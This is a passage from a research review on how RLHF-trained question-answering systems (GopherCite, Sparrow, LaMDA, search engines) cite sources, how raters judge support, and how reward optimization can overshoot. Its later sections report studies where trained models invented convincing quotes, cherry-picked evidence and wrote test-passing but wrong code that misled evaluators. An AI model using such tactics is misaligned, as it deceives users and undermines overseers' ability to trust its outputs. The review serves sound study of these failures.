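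GopherCite did less well in direct comparisons with people. Raters preferred the best version to the human-written baseline 49.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 42.9% of the time on ELI5, counting ties as half. WebGPT's 69% against Reddit answers came from an easier comparison, because Menick and colleagues used only Reddit answers that linked to a source, which tend to be better than average, and left the citations in. Their raters often chose answers based on structure, and GopherCite's claims were shorter than the Reddit answers.

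### Saying "I don't know"

GopherCite learned to answer every question. To let it decline, Menick and colleagues added a rule outside the model that shows the user "I don't know" if the best candidate answer's reward score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system more cautious without retraining. WebGPT had instead learned from its demonstrators when to avoid a question, so nobody could adjust how often it did.

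When the threshold was set so that GopherCite answered 70% of questions, the share of answers that were supported and plausible rose from 80% to over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5. Declining questions at random would not have changed either share, so the score does help identify good answers. It also identified them better than the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

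This caution also blocks good answers. On Natural Questions, answering 70% means attempting about 80 questions. If exactly 90% of those answers were good, the system would give 72 good answers and 8 bad ones, compared with 92 and 23 when it answered everything. The threshold would then have blocked 15 bad answers and 20 good ones. The same calculation for ELI5 gives 23 bad answers and 13 good ones. (The true figures are slightly better, since the shares of good answers were above 90% and 80%.) Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse an unsupported answer is than no answer. Losing 20 good answers to avoid 15 bad ones may be worthwhile for someone checking a drug dose, but probably isn't for a pub quiz.

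At this setting GopherCite scored higher than the human-written baseline's 83.5%, but the people writing those baseline answers had to answer every question. They would presumably score higher too if they could skip the hardest 30%.

### Supported but false

A low reward score can flag an answer with poor evidence, but not a false answer with convincing evidence. Menick and colleagues used TruthfulQA to find out how often GopherCite gave such false answers. One group of raters judged each claim with its quote, as before. In a separate test, raters saw the claim without its quote, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true and whether it was informative.

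| Model | Supported and plausible | True and informative | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a question-answering prompt | not tested | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |
| GopherCite, supervised, best-of-16 | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |

Since 59.3% of the answers were supported and plausible but only 22.4% were true, at least 36.9% were supported and plausible but untrue. That is more than three-fifths of the supported and plausible answers. These questions were designed to produce false answers, so the proportion would be much lower for ordinary questions, but the result shows how much the two measures can differ.

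GopherCite's answers were also true less often than those of Gopher, the model it came from, because it gave almost no answers that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". About 10% of Gopher's answers were of this kind. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed.

When asked "what does drinking red bull give you?", GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink that includes its slogan, "it gives you wings". Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, although it is false. In another case, GopherCite said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

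The raters should have rejected both answers, because the instructions said that a claim they knew to be false was not supported. Their comments suggest that they noticed the problem. But the quotes closely match the claims, and the training examples had not covered slogans or fiction, so it is understandable that the raters accepted the answers.

Menick and colleagues think the format is part of the problem, because every answer needs a quote and hardly any pages explain that an energy drink doesn't make people grow wings. Suppose one of the model's 16 attempts is "It won't give you wings", with a quote about caffeine, and another is "wings", with the drink's slogan as its quote. A reward model trained to favor supported answers will tend to choose the second, because the slogan seems to confirm that false answer, while the caffeine quote doesn't establish the true one.

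The drink is an imperfect example, because the model could have answered "caffeine" and quoted a list of ingredients. Claims that something never happened are harder to support with quotes. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require quoting every president's occupation. The format works well when someone has written a page debunking a misconception. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article on the 10 percent myth.

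The experiment doesn't show whether choosing answers with the reward model made GopherCite less truthful, because there is no TruthfulQA score for the supervised model's single answers. The false answers could have come mainly from the search results, the requirement to quote evidence, or the reward model's choices.

WebGPT did better on the same questions, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. The scores are not directly comparable, because Nakano and colleagues shortened their model's answers and scored GPT-3 automatically, and the two teams started from different language models. It is fairer to compare each system with its own base model, and WebGPT improved on GPT-3 while GopherCite did not improve on Gopher.

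Nakano and colleagues attribute WebGPT's improvement to better sources. Bing filters out some unreliable pages, and WebGPT's raters had instructions to consider whether a source was trustworthy. GopherCite's raters had no such instruction. WebGPT could also write its own searches and combine several quotes, so it could look up what Red Bull contains even if the first page it found was an advertisement. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

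### Quoting evidence in a conversation

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, addressed the same two questions in dialogue. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built it from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. A dialogue system must also decide when evidence is needed, since "How are you?" doesn't call for a quote. Raters therefore chose among four replies, two with a passage from the web and two without. Their choices trained the reward model to judge whether a reply should include evidence, as well as which reply was best.

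The full Sparrow system writes four replies without evidence and four that each use a fragment of a search result. It then picks the reply with the best combined score for preference and for following a set of rules, such as not giving financial advice. Its choice of whether to show evidence matched the raters' choice about 90% of the time.

When Sparrow showed evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply supported and plausible 78% of the time, in a sample of 220. The paper reports a margin of 2.8 percentage points and describes such margins as 90% intervals, but 2.8 points is one standard error for a sample of this size. The 90% interval is about 4.6 points either way.

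Choosing among several replies again accounts for most of the improvement. Of the supervised model's replies that came with evidence, 57% were supported and plausible when the model decided whether to search, and 76% when the reward models chose the best of eight replies. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 78%, a difference well within the margin of error. Sparrow showed evidence in 84% of the cases where raters thought it was needed, so about 66% of those cases ended with a supported, plausible reply. The figure was about 69% for the supervised model with best-of-eight.

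Glaese and colleagues tested Sparrow and GopherCite on GopherCite's 121 ELI5 questions, making Sparrow search every time. Sparrow scored 54% and GopherCite 59%, with margins of error of over 7 points each, so the 78% does not mean that Sparrow was better at supporting its answers. GopherCite had scored 66.9% on the same questions in the earlier study. New raters alone might explain the 8-point drop, so small differences between studies may not mean much.

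In the same test, raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time, although evidence supported Sparrow's answers no more often than GopherCite's. Something other than support evidently influenced the raters' choices, even though both systems were trained to provide it.

Glaese and colleagues also checked whether Sparrow's statements were true, which the raters' two questions could not establish. Some of the researchers looked up the claims in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted model that had no search. They judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They rated 63% fully true, compared with 44% for the other model. The two systems differed in both training and access to the web, so the comparison doesn't show how much either contributed. Raters had also chosen freely what to ask, and the researchers say it is not hard to find questions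 Sparrow gets wrong.

Evidence sometimes made Sparrow's behaviour worse. When people tried to get it to break its rules, it often found convincing web pages to back up medical or financial advice, and even stereotypes. The study did not examine whether sources were trustworthy, so a forum post that matched the reply could count as support.

Google's dialogue model LaMDA learned to use sources without any comparisons. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers search for evidence when a draft reply contained a claim that needed checking, rewrite the reply to fit what they found and add the web address. The model, which has up to 137 billion parameters, then learned to imitate both the searches and the rewrites from 40,000 turns of conversation.

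In one conversation, a user asks LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The model's first draft says that she inspired the painter Miró, which can't be right, because she held her first solo exhibitions in the 1970s, after most of Miró's career was over. The model searches for the two names together, finds nothing to support the claim, and replaces it with the fact that she practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The user sees only the corrected reply and its source.

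Raters checked LaMDA's replies to 784 turns of conversation. Of the replies that made claims about the outside world, 73.2% were "grounded", meaning that a known source supported them. This figure is not comparable with Sparrow's 78%, because a grounded reply only has to agree with some authoritative source, while Sparrow's raters had to be convinced by the passage on the screen. Thoppilan and colleagues also report a "citation accuracy" of 65%, meaning that 65% of the replies that needed a source included a web address, whether or not the page supported the claim.

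LaMDA became more grounded at each stage of fine-tuning, though it stayed well behind crowdworkers who could use the same search tools. Imitation was evidently enough for much of the task, at least for simple questions of fact, where the researchers say they made most of their progress. A correction also gives the model more specific information than a comparison does, because it shows which statement was wrong and what to write instead. Thoppilan and colleagues did not then train LaMDA on comparisons, so we can't tell how much those would have added to the 73.2%.

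## Do people prefer faithful answers?

Unlike GopherCite's ratings, most preference data contain only an overall choice, so it matters how far support for an answer sways that choice.

People say accuracy matters a great deal when asked in general terms. In a late-2023 survey, 1,396 people living in 35 countries rated how important several qualities were in an AI's responses, from 0 to 100. Being factual and informative averaged 88.7, just behind helpfulness at 89.6 and well ahead of creativity at 69.8. The same people then scored competing responses to their own prompts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these stated priorities with the scores. Length, formatting and refusal language, which were not in the survey, were related to the scores at least as closely as text measures designed to match the stated priorities.

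The survey answers were still informative, since people who gave a quality higher priority favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it. They seem to reward the qualities they perceive, but none of these measures involved checking facts, so the study can't show how well perceived factuality matches actual factuality.

### What goes into an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this more directly in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They used 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most written by four language models and the rest taken from the datasets' reference texts. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten types of error each text contained. "Factuality" errors were false statements about the world. "Inconsistency" errors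 were failures of faithfulness, because they misrepresented material in the request, such as the article to be summarised.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. Each error type's weight is the expected drop in the score when that error is present. Six of the ten types had a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score by far the most, while factuality and inconsistency errors lowered it much less. The other four types each occurred in under 1% of the texts, so the regression provides little evidence about their effects.

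If these weights hold elsewhere, a system with weak evidence would lose more by declining to answer than by making something up.

A small weight can mean that raters don't mind an error or that they don't notice it. Failure to notice was certainly part of the problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers reached 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. Noisy labels also pull a regression weight towards zero, so factuality would have received a smaller weight than refusal even if raters had minded both equally.

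Another result suggests that raters find it hard to judge errors separately from overall quality. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that the model had written for a different request. Raters correctly scored these texts lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the request.

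### Confident wording

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in either an authoritative style or a cautious, uncertain one. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

Crowdworkers missed many of the factual and inconsistency errors. They missed more of them in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. According to the crowdworkers, the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone. According to the researchers, they contained fewer, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims. (Both figures leave out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%.)

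The missed inconsistency errors matter most for faithfulness. A rater can find them by comparing the text with the request, without any research, so the effort of looking things up can't fully explain why raters miss errors.

Assertive texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores. The missed errors are stronger evidence of an effect of tone, because the hidden instructions set the tone and the researchers' checks account for changes in the true error rate. However, the people who did those checks knew what they were testing, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

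### Useful answers with poor citations

Liu and colleagues looked for the same gap in commercial products. In early 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. The queries ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
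| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Raters found YouChat the most useful, although its citations fully supported only about one in nine of its statements. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness score. Across the four systems, citation precision and usefulness had a correlation of −0.96.

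That correlation is striking, but it rests on only four data points, and the usefulness scores span less than a third of a point. It stays negative whichever system is left out. The correlation between citation recall and usefulness is less stable, at about −0.5 for all four systems but about +0.96 without YouChat. The safest reading is that raters' usefulness scores were of little help in identifying bad citations, not that bad citations make answers seem useful.

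Liu and colleagues think copying explains the pattern. They measured how closely each statement matched the sentences supporting it, and Bing Chat's statements matched most closely. A page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately, but the answer was of little use.

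The copying summarisers of 2019 didn't have this problem, because their source was the text the reader wanted summarised. So faithfulness and usefulness need not conflict. They conflicted here because the search had found the wrong pages, and a system that stays close to an irrelevant page will be faithful but unhelpful.

### Votes on search-based answers

Liu and colleagues studied four systems using paid raters. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people asking their own questions. Each user saw answers from two anonymous models with web search and could vote for the better answer. The researchers modelled the votes with the same formula that reward models use, adding features of the answers to see which features went with more votes.

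A one-unit difference in length on the paper's normalised scale corresponds to a 58% chance that people prefer the longer answer (coefficient 0.334). The same difference in the number of citations corresponds to a 55% chance that they prefer the answer with more citations (coefficient 0.209). Length mattered less than half as much for simple factual questions.

The type of source mattered less than the number. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, with coefficients between 0.057 and 0.073, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, with a coefficient of −0.071. When the researchers inspected losing answers that cited Wikipedia, they found that the articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events, so the result may not reflect a preference for poor sources.

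Miroyan and colleagues tested whether citation support affected the votes by using a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations. The model split each answer into claims and judged whether the cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to each claim. The coefficient for the effect on votes was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. A reward model that learned these votes perfectly would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

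Both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, because an answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of every kind. In some of the "irrelevant" citations, the claim departed only subtly from the page. The sample of 800 conversations may also have been too small to detect a moderate penalty for contradictions. Miroyan and colleagues describe all these results as correlations.

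They also compared one model with and without web search in a general chat arena, hiding the search version's inline citations so that they couldn't sway users. Over 544 comparisons the two versions did about equally well, but users preferred the search version on factual questions (p = 0.012). So people do reward something about the content of a well-researched answer. It may be the precise names, dates and figures, but invented ones can look just as precise.

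### Citations and trust

Experiments can separate the effect of a citation from that of the answer around it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. They randomly varied whether people saw reference links, and whether those links were valid or were broken or invented. Links made people trust the results more and made them more willing to share them, and invalid links had as much effect as valid ones.

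The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for those who didn't work in technology. Links significantly raised both trust and willingness to share for three of the nine questions, including one about inflation, but not for the questions about vaccines or gun control.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers, but random citations raised it less than relevant ones. The 303 participants each asked the chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the researchers replaced the citations with random links from other people's questions. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links may have done worse here because participants could hover over a citation to see its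 web address and notice that it was off topic. They might not notice a broken link this way without clicking it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a result in the opposite direction. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with responses from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them rely more on its right answers and less on its wrong ones.

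Participants in this experiment had to find a correct answer, and the sources could help them. Li and Aral instead asked people how much they trusted a text, often about a contested policy, so participants had less reason to check. Sources can help people catch errors, but only if the sources are relevant to the question and people have a reason to read them.

### How often readers check

Most readers don't open the sources an answer cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in Google's AI-written summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. The true rate of clicks on cited sources is probably still low, although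 the Pew Research Center team counted clicks on only the first three sources and reloaded the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some pages may not match what people saw.

People check citations more in experiments, but still not much. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation on just under 10% of the answers that had citations, and 42% of participants did so at least once. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they disliked what they found or were suspicious to begin with.

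People may not check references even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%, and satisfaction with most systems was above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to estimate a click rate for other people, but this group mostly judged accuracy by reading the answer.

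### Can raters learn to attend to support?

Many of these results come from people with little or no training, and trained raters may do better. Hosking and colleagues suggest using precise instructions, more examples and a selected pool of trained and motivated raters, but they did not test these measures.

Other studies suggest that selected people can judge fairly consistently whether a source supports an answer when they are asked directly and shown the page. When GopherCite's raters were asked this question, they rejected nearly all correct answers paired with a random sentence. The 34 raters who worked for Liu and colleagues had passed a qualification test and received personal feedback on their mistakes. When three of them judged the same answer, any two agreed at least 82% of the time.

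Raters trained to check support won't necessarily give it much weight in an overall verdict. In Liu and colleagues' study, the same raters who found YouChat the most useful system then found that most of its statements lacked support. They had to score usefulness before checking the citations, so their training couldn't help them at that point. Liu and colleagues did not test the reverse order, which would have shown whether raters lower their scores after checking the citations. GopherCite avoided the problem by instructing raters to put support and plausibility ahead of other preferences.

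Checking evidence can be hard even for experts whose job includes judging it. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 academic peer reviewers. Of these, 47% said that verifying citations took substantial mental effort, and 43% named unfamiliarity with the field as a barrier.

Putting the evidence next to a claim should make the claim easier to check. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers unfold extracts from a source beneath a claim, with explanations of how each extract relates to it. The extracts are probably safer than the explanations, since raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment did worse when they saw the helper's reasoning and it was wrong.

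The evidence on how such displays affect ordinary users is mixed. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people writing with an AI system went back to check sources somewhat more often when the sources stayed visible in a sidebar than when they were in a collapsible list. The type of display had no significant effect on trust or confidence. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compares four ways of showing sources with showing none, and reports little effect on how credible people found the answers, but the sidebar made people agree more with claims about the topic. This is a success if they agreed because they had read good evidence, but a sidebar of sources may also persuade people who never read them.

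A research team can test its raters, tell them to open every citation, and pay them for the time they spend, which was four minutes per answer in the study by Liu and colleagues. A company that trains a model on its users' votes can't do any of this, so if it wants to reward answers that are supported by their sources, it has to measure that support separately from user preference.

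## Does training for approval make errors harder to notice?

Raters miss some errors before training, and training then favors outputs that score well with a model of those raters. Stiennon and colleagues studied the effect of too much optimization against such a model. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using different KL penalties so that some policies moved much further from the supervised model than others. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the human references.

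A little training improved the summaries, but with more training, raters liked them less, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. The paper includes summaries from a policy with a KL distance of 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 for the main models. These summaries kept the rough gist of each post but were long, poor and full of oddities, so anyone who read one would have noticed that something had gone wrong.

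### Where quality peaks

Collecting enough human comparisons to trace this curve precisely is far too expensive for most teams. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked how the gold score changed.

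They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain wears off. Both depend on the method and the proxy reward model. Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, which gives the following results.

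| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of R | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / 4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the whole gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, quality peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws per question. The entire gain disappears at 16 nats, but reaching that distance would take about 24 million draws. Best-of-n therefore tends to exhaust the available computing power before it does much damage. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, since each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

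Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there would be infinite.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the policy moves beyond the kinds of text the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high proxy scores would partly select for high noise, but the gold score would still rise. If the gold score and the noise had equal variance, the gold score would rise half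 as much as the proxy score.

Larger proxy reward models had a lower β, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of data. (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes up the problem of finding accurate laws for this kind of training.)

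The KL penalty is supposed to prevent over-optimisation, but it worked like stopping training early. A policy trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as an unpenalised policy at the same KL distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Retraining the reward model as the policy changes, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, should help more. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k with the same α and β, their gains add up to

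R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

This is βd log k more than a single round would give. It can't hold for any number of rounds, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

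### Fooling a reward model and fooling a person

In these experiments the gold reward model is right by definition, whereas human raters can be wrong. Gao and colleagues name this difference as the main limitation of their work. Their setup leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they really want, including cases where raters choose an output that only appears to be what they asked for.

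This gap matters because raters may notice some of the errors that a reward model scores highly and miss others. One of the reward models in the summarisation study often scored a summary higher when it ended with an irrelevant "What should I do?" A policy that exploited this would get high scores from the reward model, but a rater who read the summary could still mark it down. Suppose instead that a summary of the Harwick bridge article says the lorry ban lasts "until March" when it should say "until May". If raters in a hurry miss the mistake and like the precise date, a policy that writes such summaries will get high ratings from them as well.

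Larger models, more comparisons and earlier stopping all bring the reward closer to raters' judgments, but they don't correct the raters' own mistakes. Even a reward model that predicted those judgments perfectly would reward an output with the wrong month whenever raters did. These mistakes are also harder to detect. If a policy exploits only the reward model's errors, raters' approval falls, and the team can go back to an earlier version. But if it exploits mistakes that raters miss, their approval keeps rising and the team gets no warning.

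Learning to fool people should be harder than learning to fool the reward model, because the policy receives only the reward model's scores in training and no feedback from the people who will judge it later. Anything it learns that fools the reward model would also have to work on those people.

### An experiment with rushed readers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to notice. Their main task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had established which answer was right.

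The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 531 examples of answers with arguments. They then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. The "task-specific" reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages, and the "general" one on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers to their own questions.

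The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The team had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a training round, particularly anyone who simply agreed with the model. Each evaluator had three minutes to read the question, the passage and the model's argument, and say how confident they were that the answer was right. A correct judgment earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. Evaluators never saw the same question twice and did not know which model had written the argument.

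The team compared the model before and after PPO on 250 questions.

| Measure | General reward model | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed, so better answers don't explain the extra approval. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators judged the answers less accurately than random guessing would have.

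The last row counts only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. If about half the answers were right both before and after training, the other two rows imply that false approvals rose by roughly 17 and 22 points across all questions, slightly less than the last row suggests. They also imply that, with the task-specific reward model, evaluators approved right answers about 10 points less often, so they had become worse at recognizing both right and wrong answers.

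Most evaluators made more errors after the model was trained (76% with the general reward model and 71% with the task-specific one), so a few gullible evaluators can't account for this. The average increase was statistically significant in both cases (p = 0.003). Evaluators used nearly all of their three minutes with both versions of the model, so the time they spent gives no sign that they tried less hard.

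### How wrong answers became convincing

The model invented evidence before PPO too, but some of it was nonsense or supported the other answer. After PPO, the invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the earlier model gave a vague argument about publishers saving money, while the later one gave long "quotes" full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed with the later model because the "statement and statistics" supported its answer.

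The later model also cherry-picked real text. Both the earlier and later models wrongly said that the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were aliens rather than robots, and quoted the story as support. Evaluators noticed that the earlier model's quote didn't rule out robots, but found that the later model had provided "the evidence needed". Checking whether quotes appear in the story would expose invented ones, but not real ones chosen unfairly.

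Other arguments from the later model were more consistent. The earlier model sometimes defended one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. The later model stuck to its choice, and its faulty causal claims were subtler. These are selected examples, and Wen and colleagues do not report how common each tactic was.

In a control run, the model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer. Correctness rose, while false approvals rose much less than with the reward models. Evaluators often said they were unsure, because the reward had not encouraged convincing explanations. This suggests that PPO itself was not the cause, but it doesn't show that human judgments have to be, since any reward for persuasive arguments might have had the same effect.

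### What the reward models never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this study and found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that neither reward model had access to the passage during PPO. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so it could score the argument on how convincing it sounded but not on whether it was true to the passage.

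The policy itself saw little more, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. When they ran the original code themselves, each resulting policy chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The supervised model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. A policy that ignores the question when choosing its answer will be right about half the time, and can raise its reward only by arguing better.

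The control run complicates this account. If it used the same shortened passages, its rise in correctness means that the model could learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from the passages that contained enough information or from the wording of the options. But a reward model that could not see the story gave little incentive to learn this.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both the reward model and the policy the full story, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

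To see which change mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but hid the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile. It is weaker evidence about people, because a policy could become more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same.

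Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that popular training software often cuts texts short, but accepted that the leading AI companies have the resources to train on long texts. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice, and that other papers cite it on that basis. The objection is fair. The appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could not have worked out what was missing.

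### Which findings survive

The finding that people approved many more wrong answers from the later model is still valid, whatever happened in training. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary preference training produces this effect by itself.

It doesn't refute the claim either, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the evaluation with people. Their repaired policy still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. If evaluators approved 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study, the wrong answers they approved would fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, because the model would give fewer wrong answers. Training could therefore make the model more reliable overall while making each remaining error harder to catch.

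The two reward models gave similar results despite learning from very different data. But neither could read the passage, so their similar results are weak evidence about whether the choice of reward model matters among models that can. Only the run with the general reward model has been repeated with this problem fixed.

The time limit is a separate concern. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. They got more than 40% of judgments wrong even before PPO. The limit was the same for both versions, so it can't explain why they did worse after PPO, but with 20 minutes they might have caught many of the invented quotes. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or compare more and less skilled evaluators.

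Results from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are also hard to extrapolate. A stronger model would answer more questions correctly but would probably defend its mistakes more persuasively, so the number of unnoticed errors could rise or fall. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, but that result concerns exploiting a reward model, not a person. They also warn that their formulas may fail once models are capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model.

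These objections apply less to the study's programming task. A 7-billion-parameter coding model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests of each program, which imitated the quick tests people write for themselves. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward. The trained model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The training had flaws too. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

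Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that might have helped the evaluators by using a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. The detector had been almost perfect on programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained with PPO.

### Summaries and cited answers

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Chandna and colleagues tested summaries or answers with citations, so any lesson for those tasks is an inference. The safest inference is that training can reward a policy for being right if the reward model can compare its arguments with the source, but otherwise can only reward it for sounding right.

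On this view, summaries of short texts such as Reddit posts are at fairly low risk, because raters can read the whole source and the reward model can process all of it. Summaries of books or long reports are more like the QuALITY experiment, because few raters will read the source and the reward model may receive only part of it.

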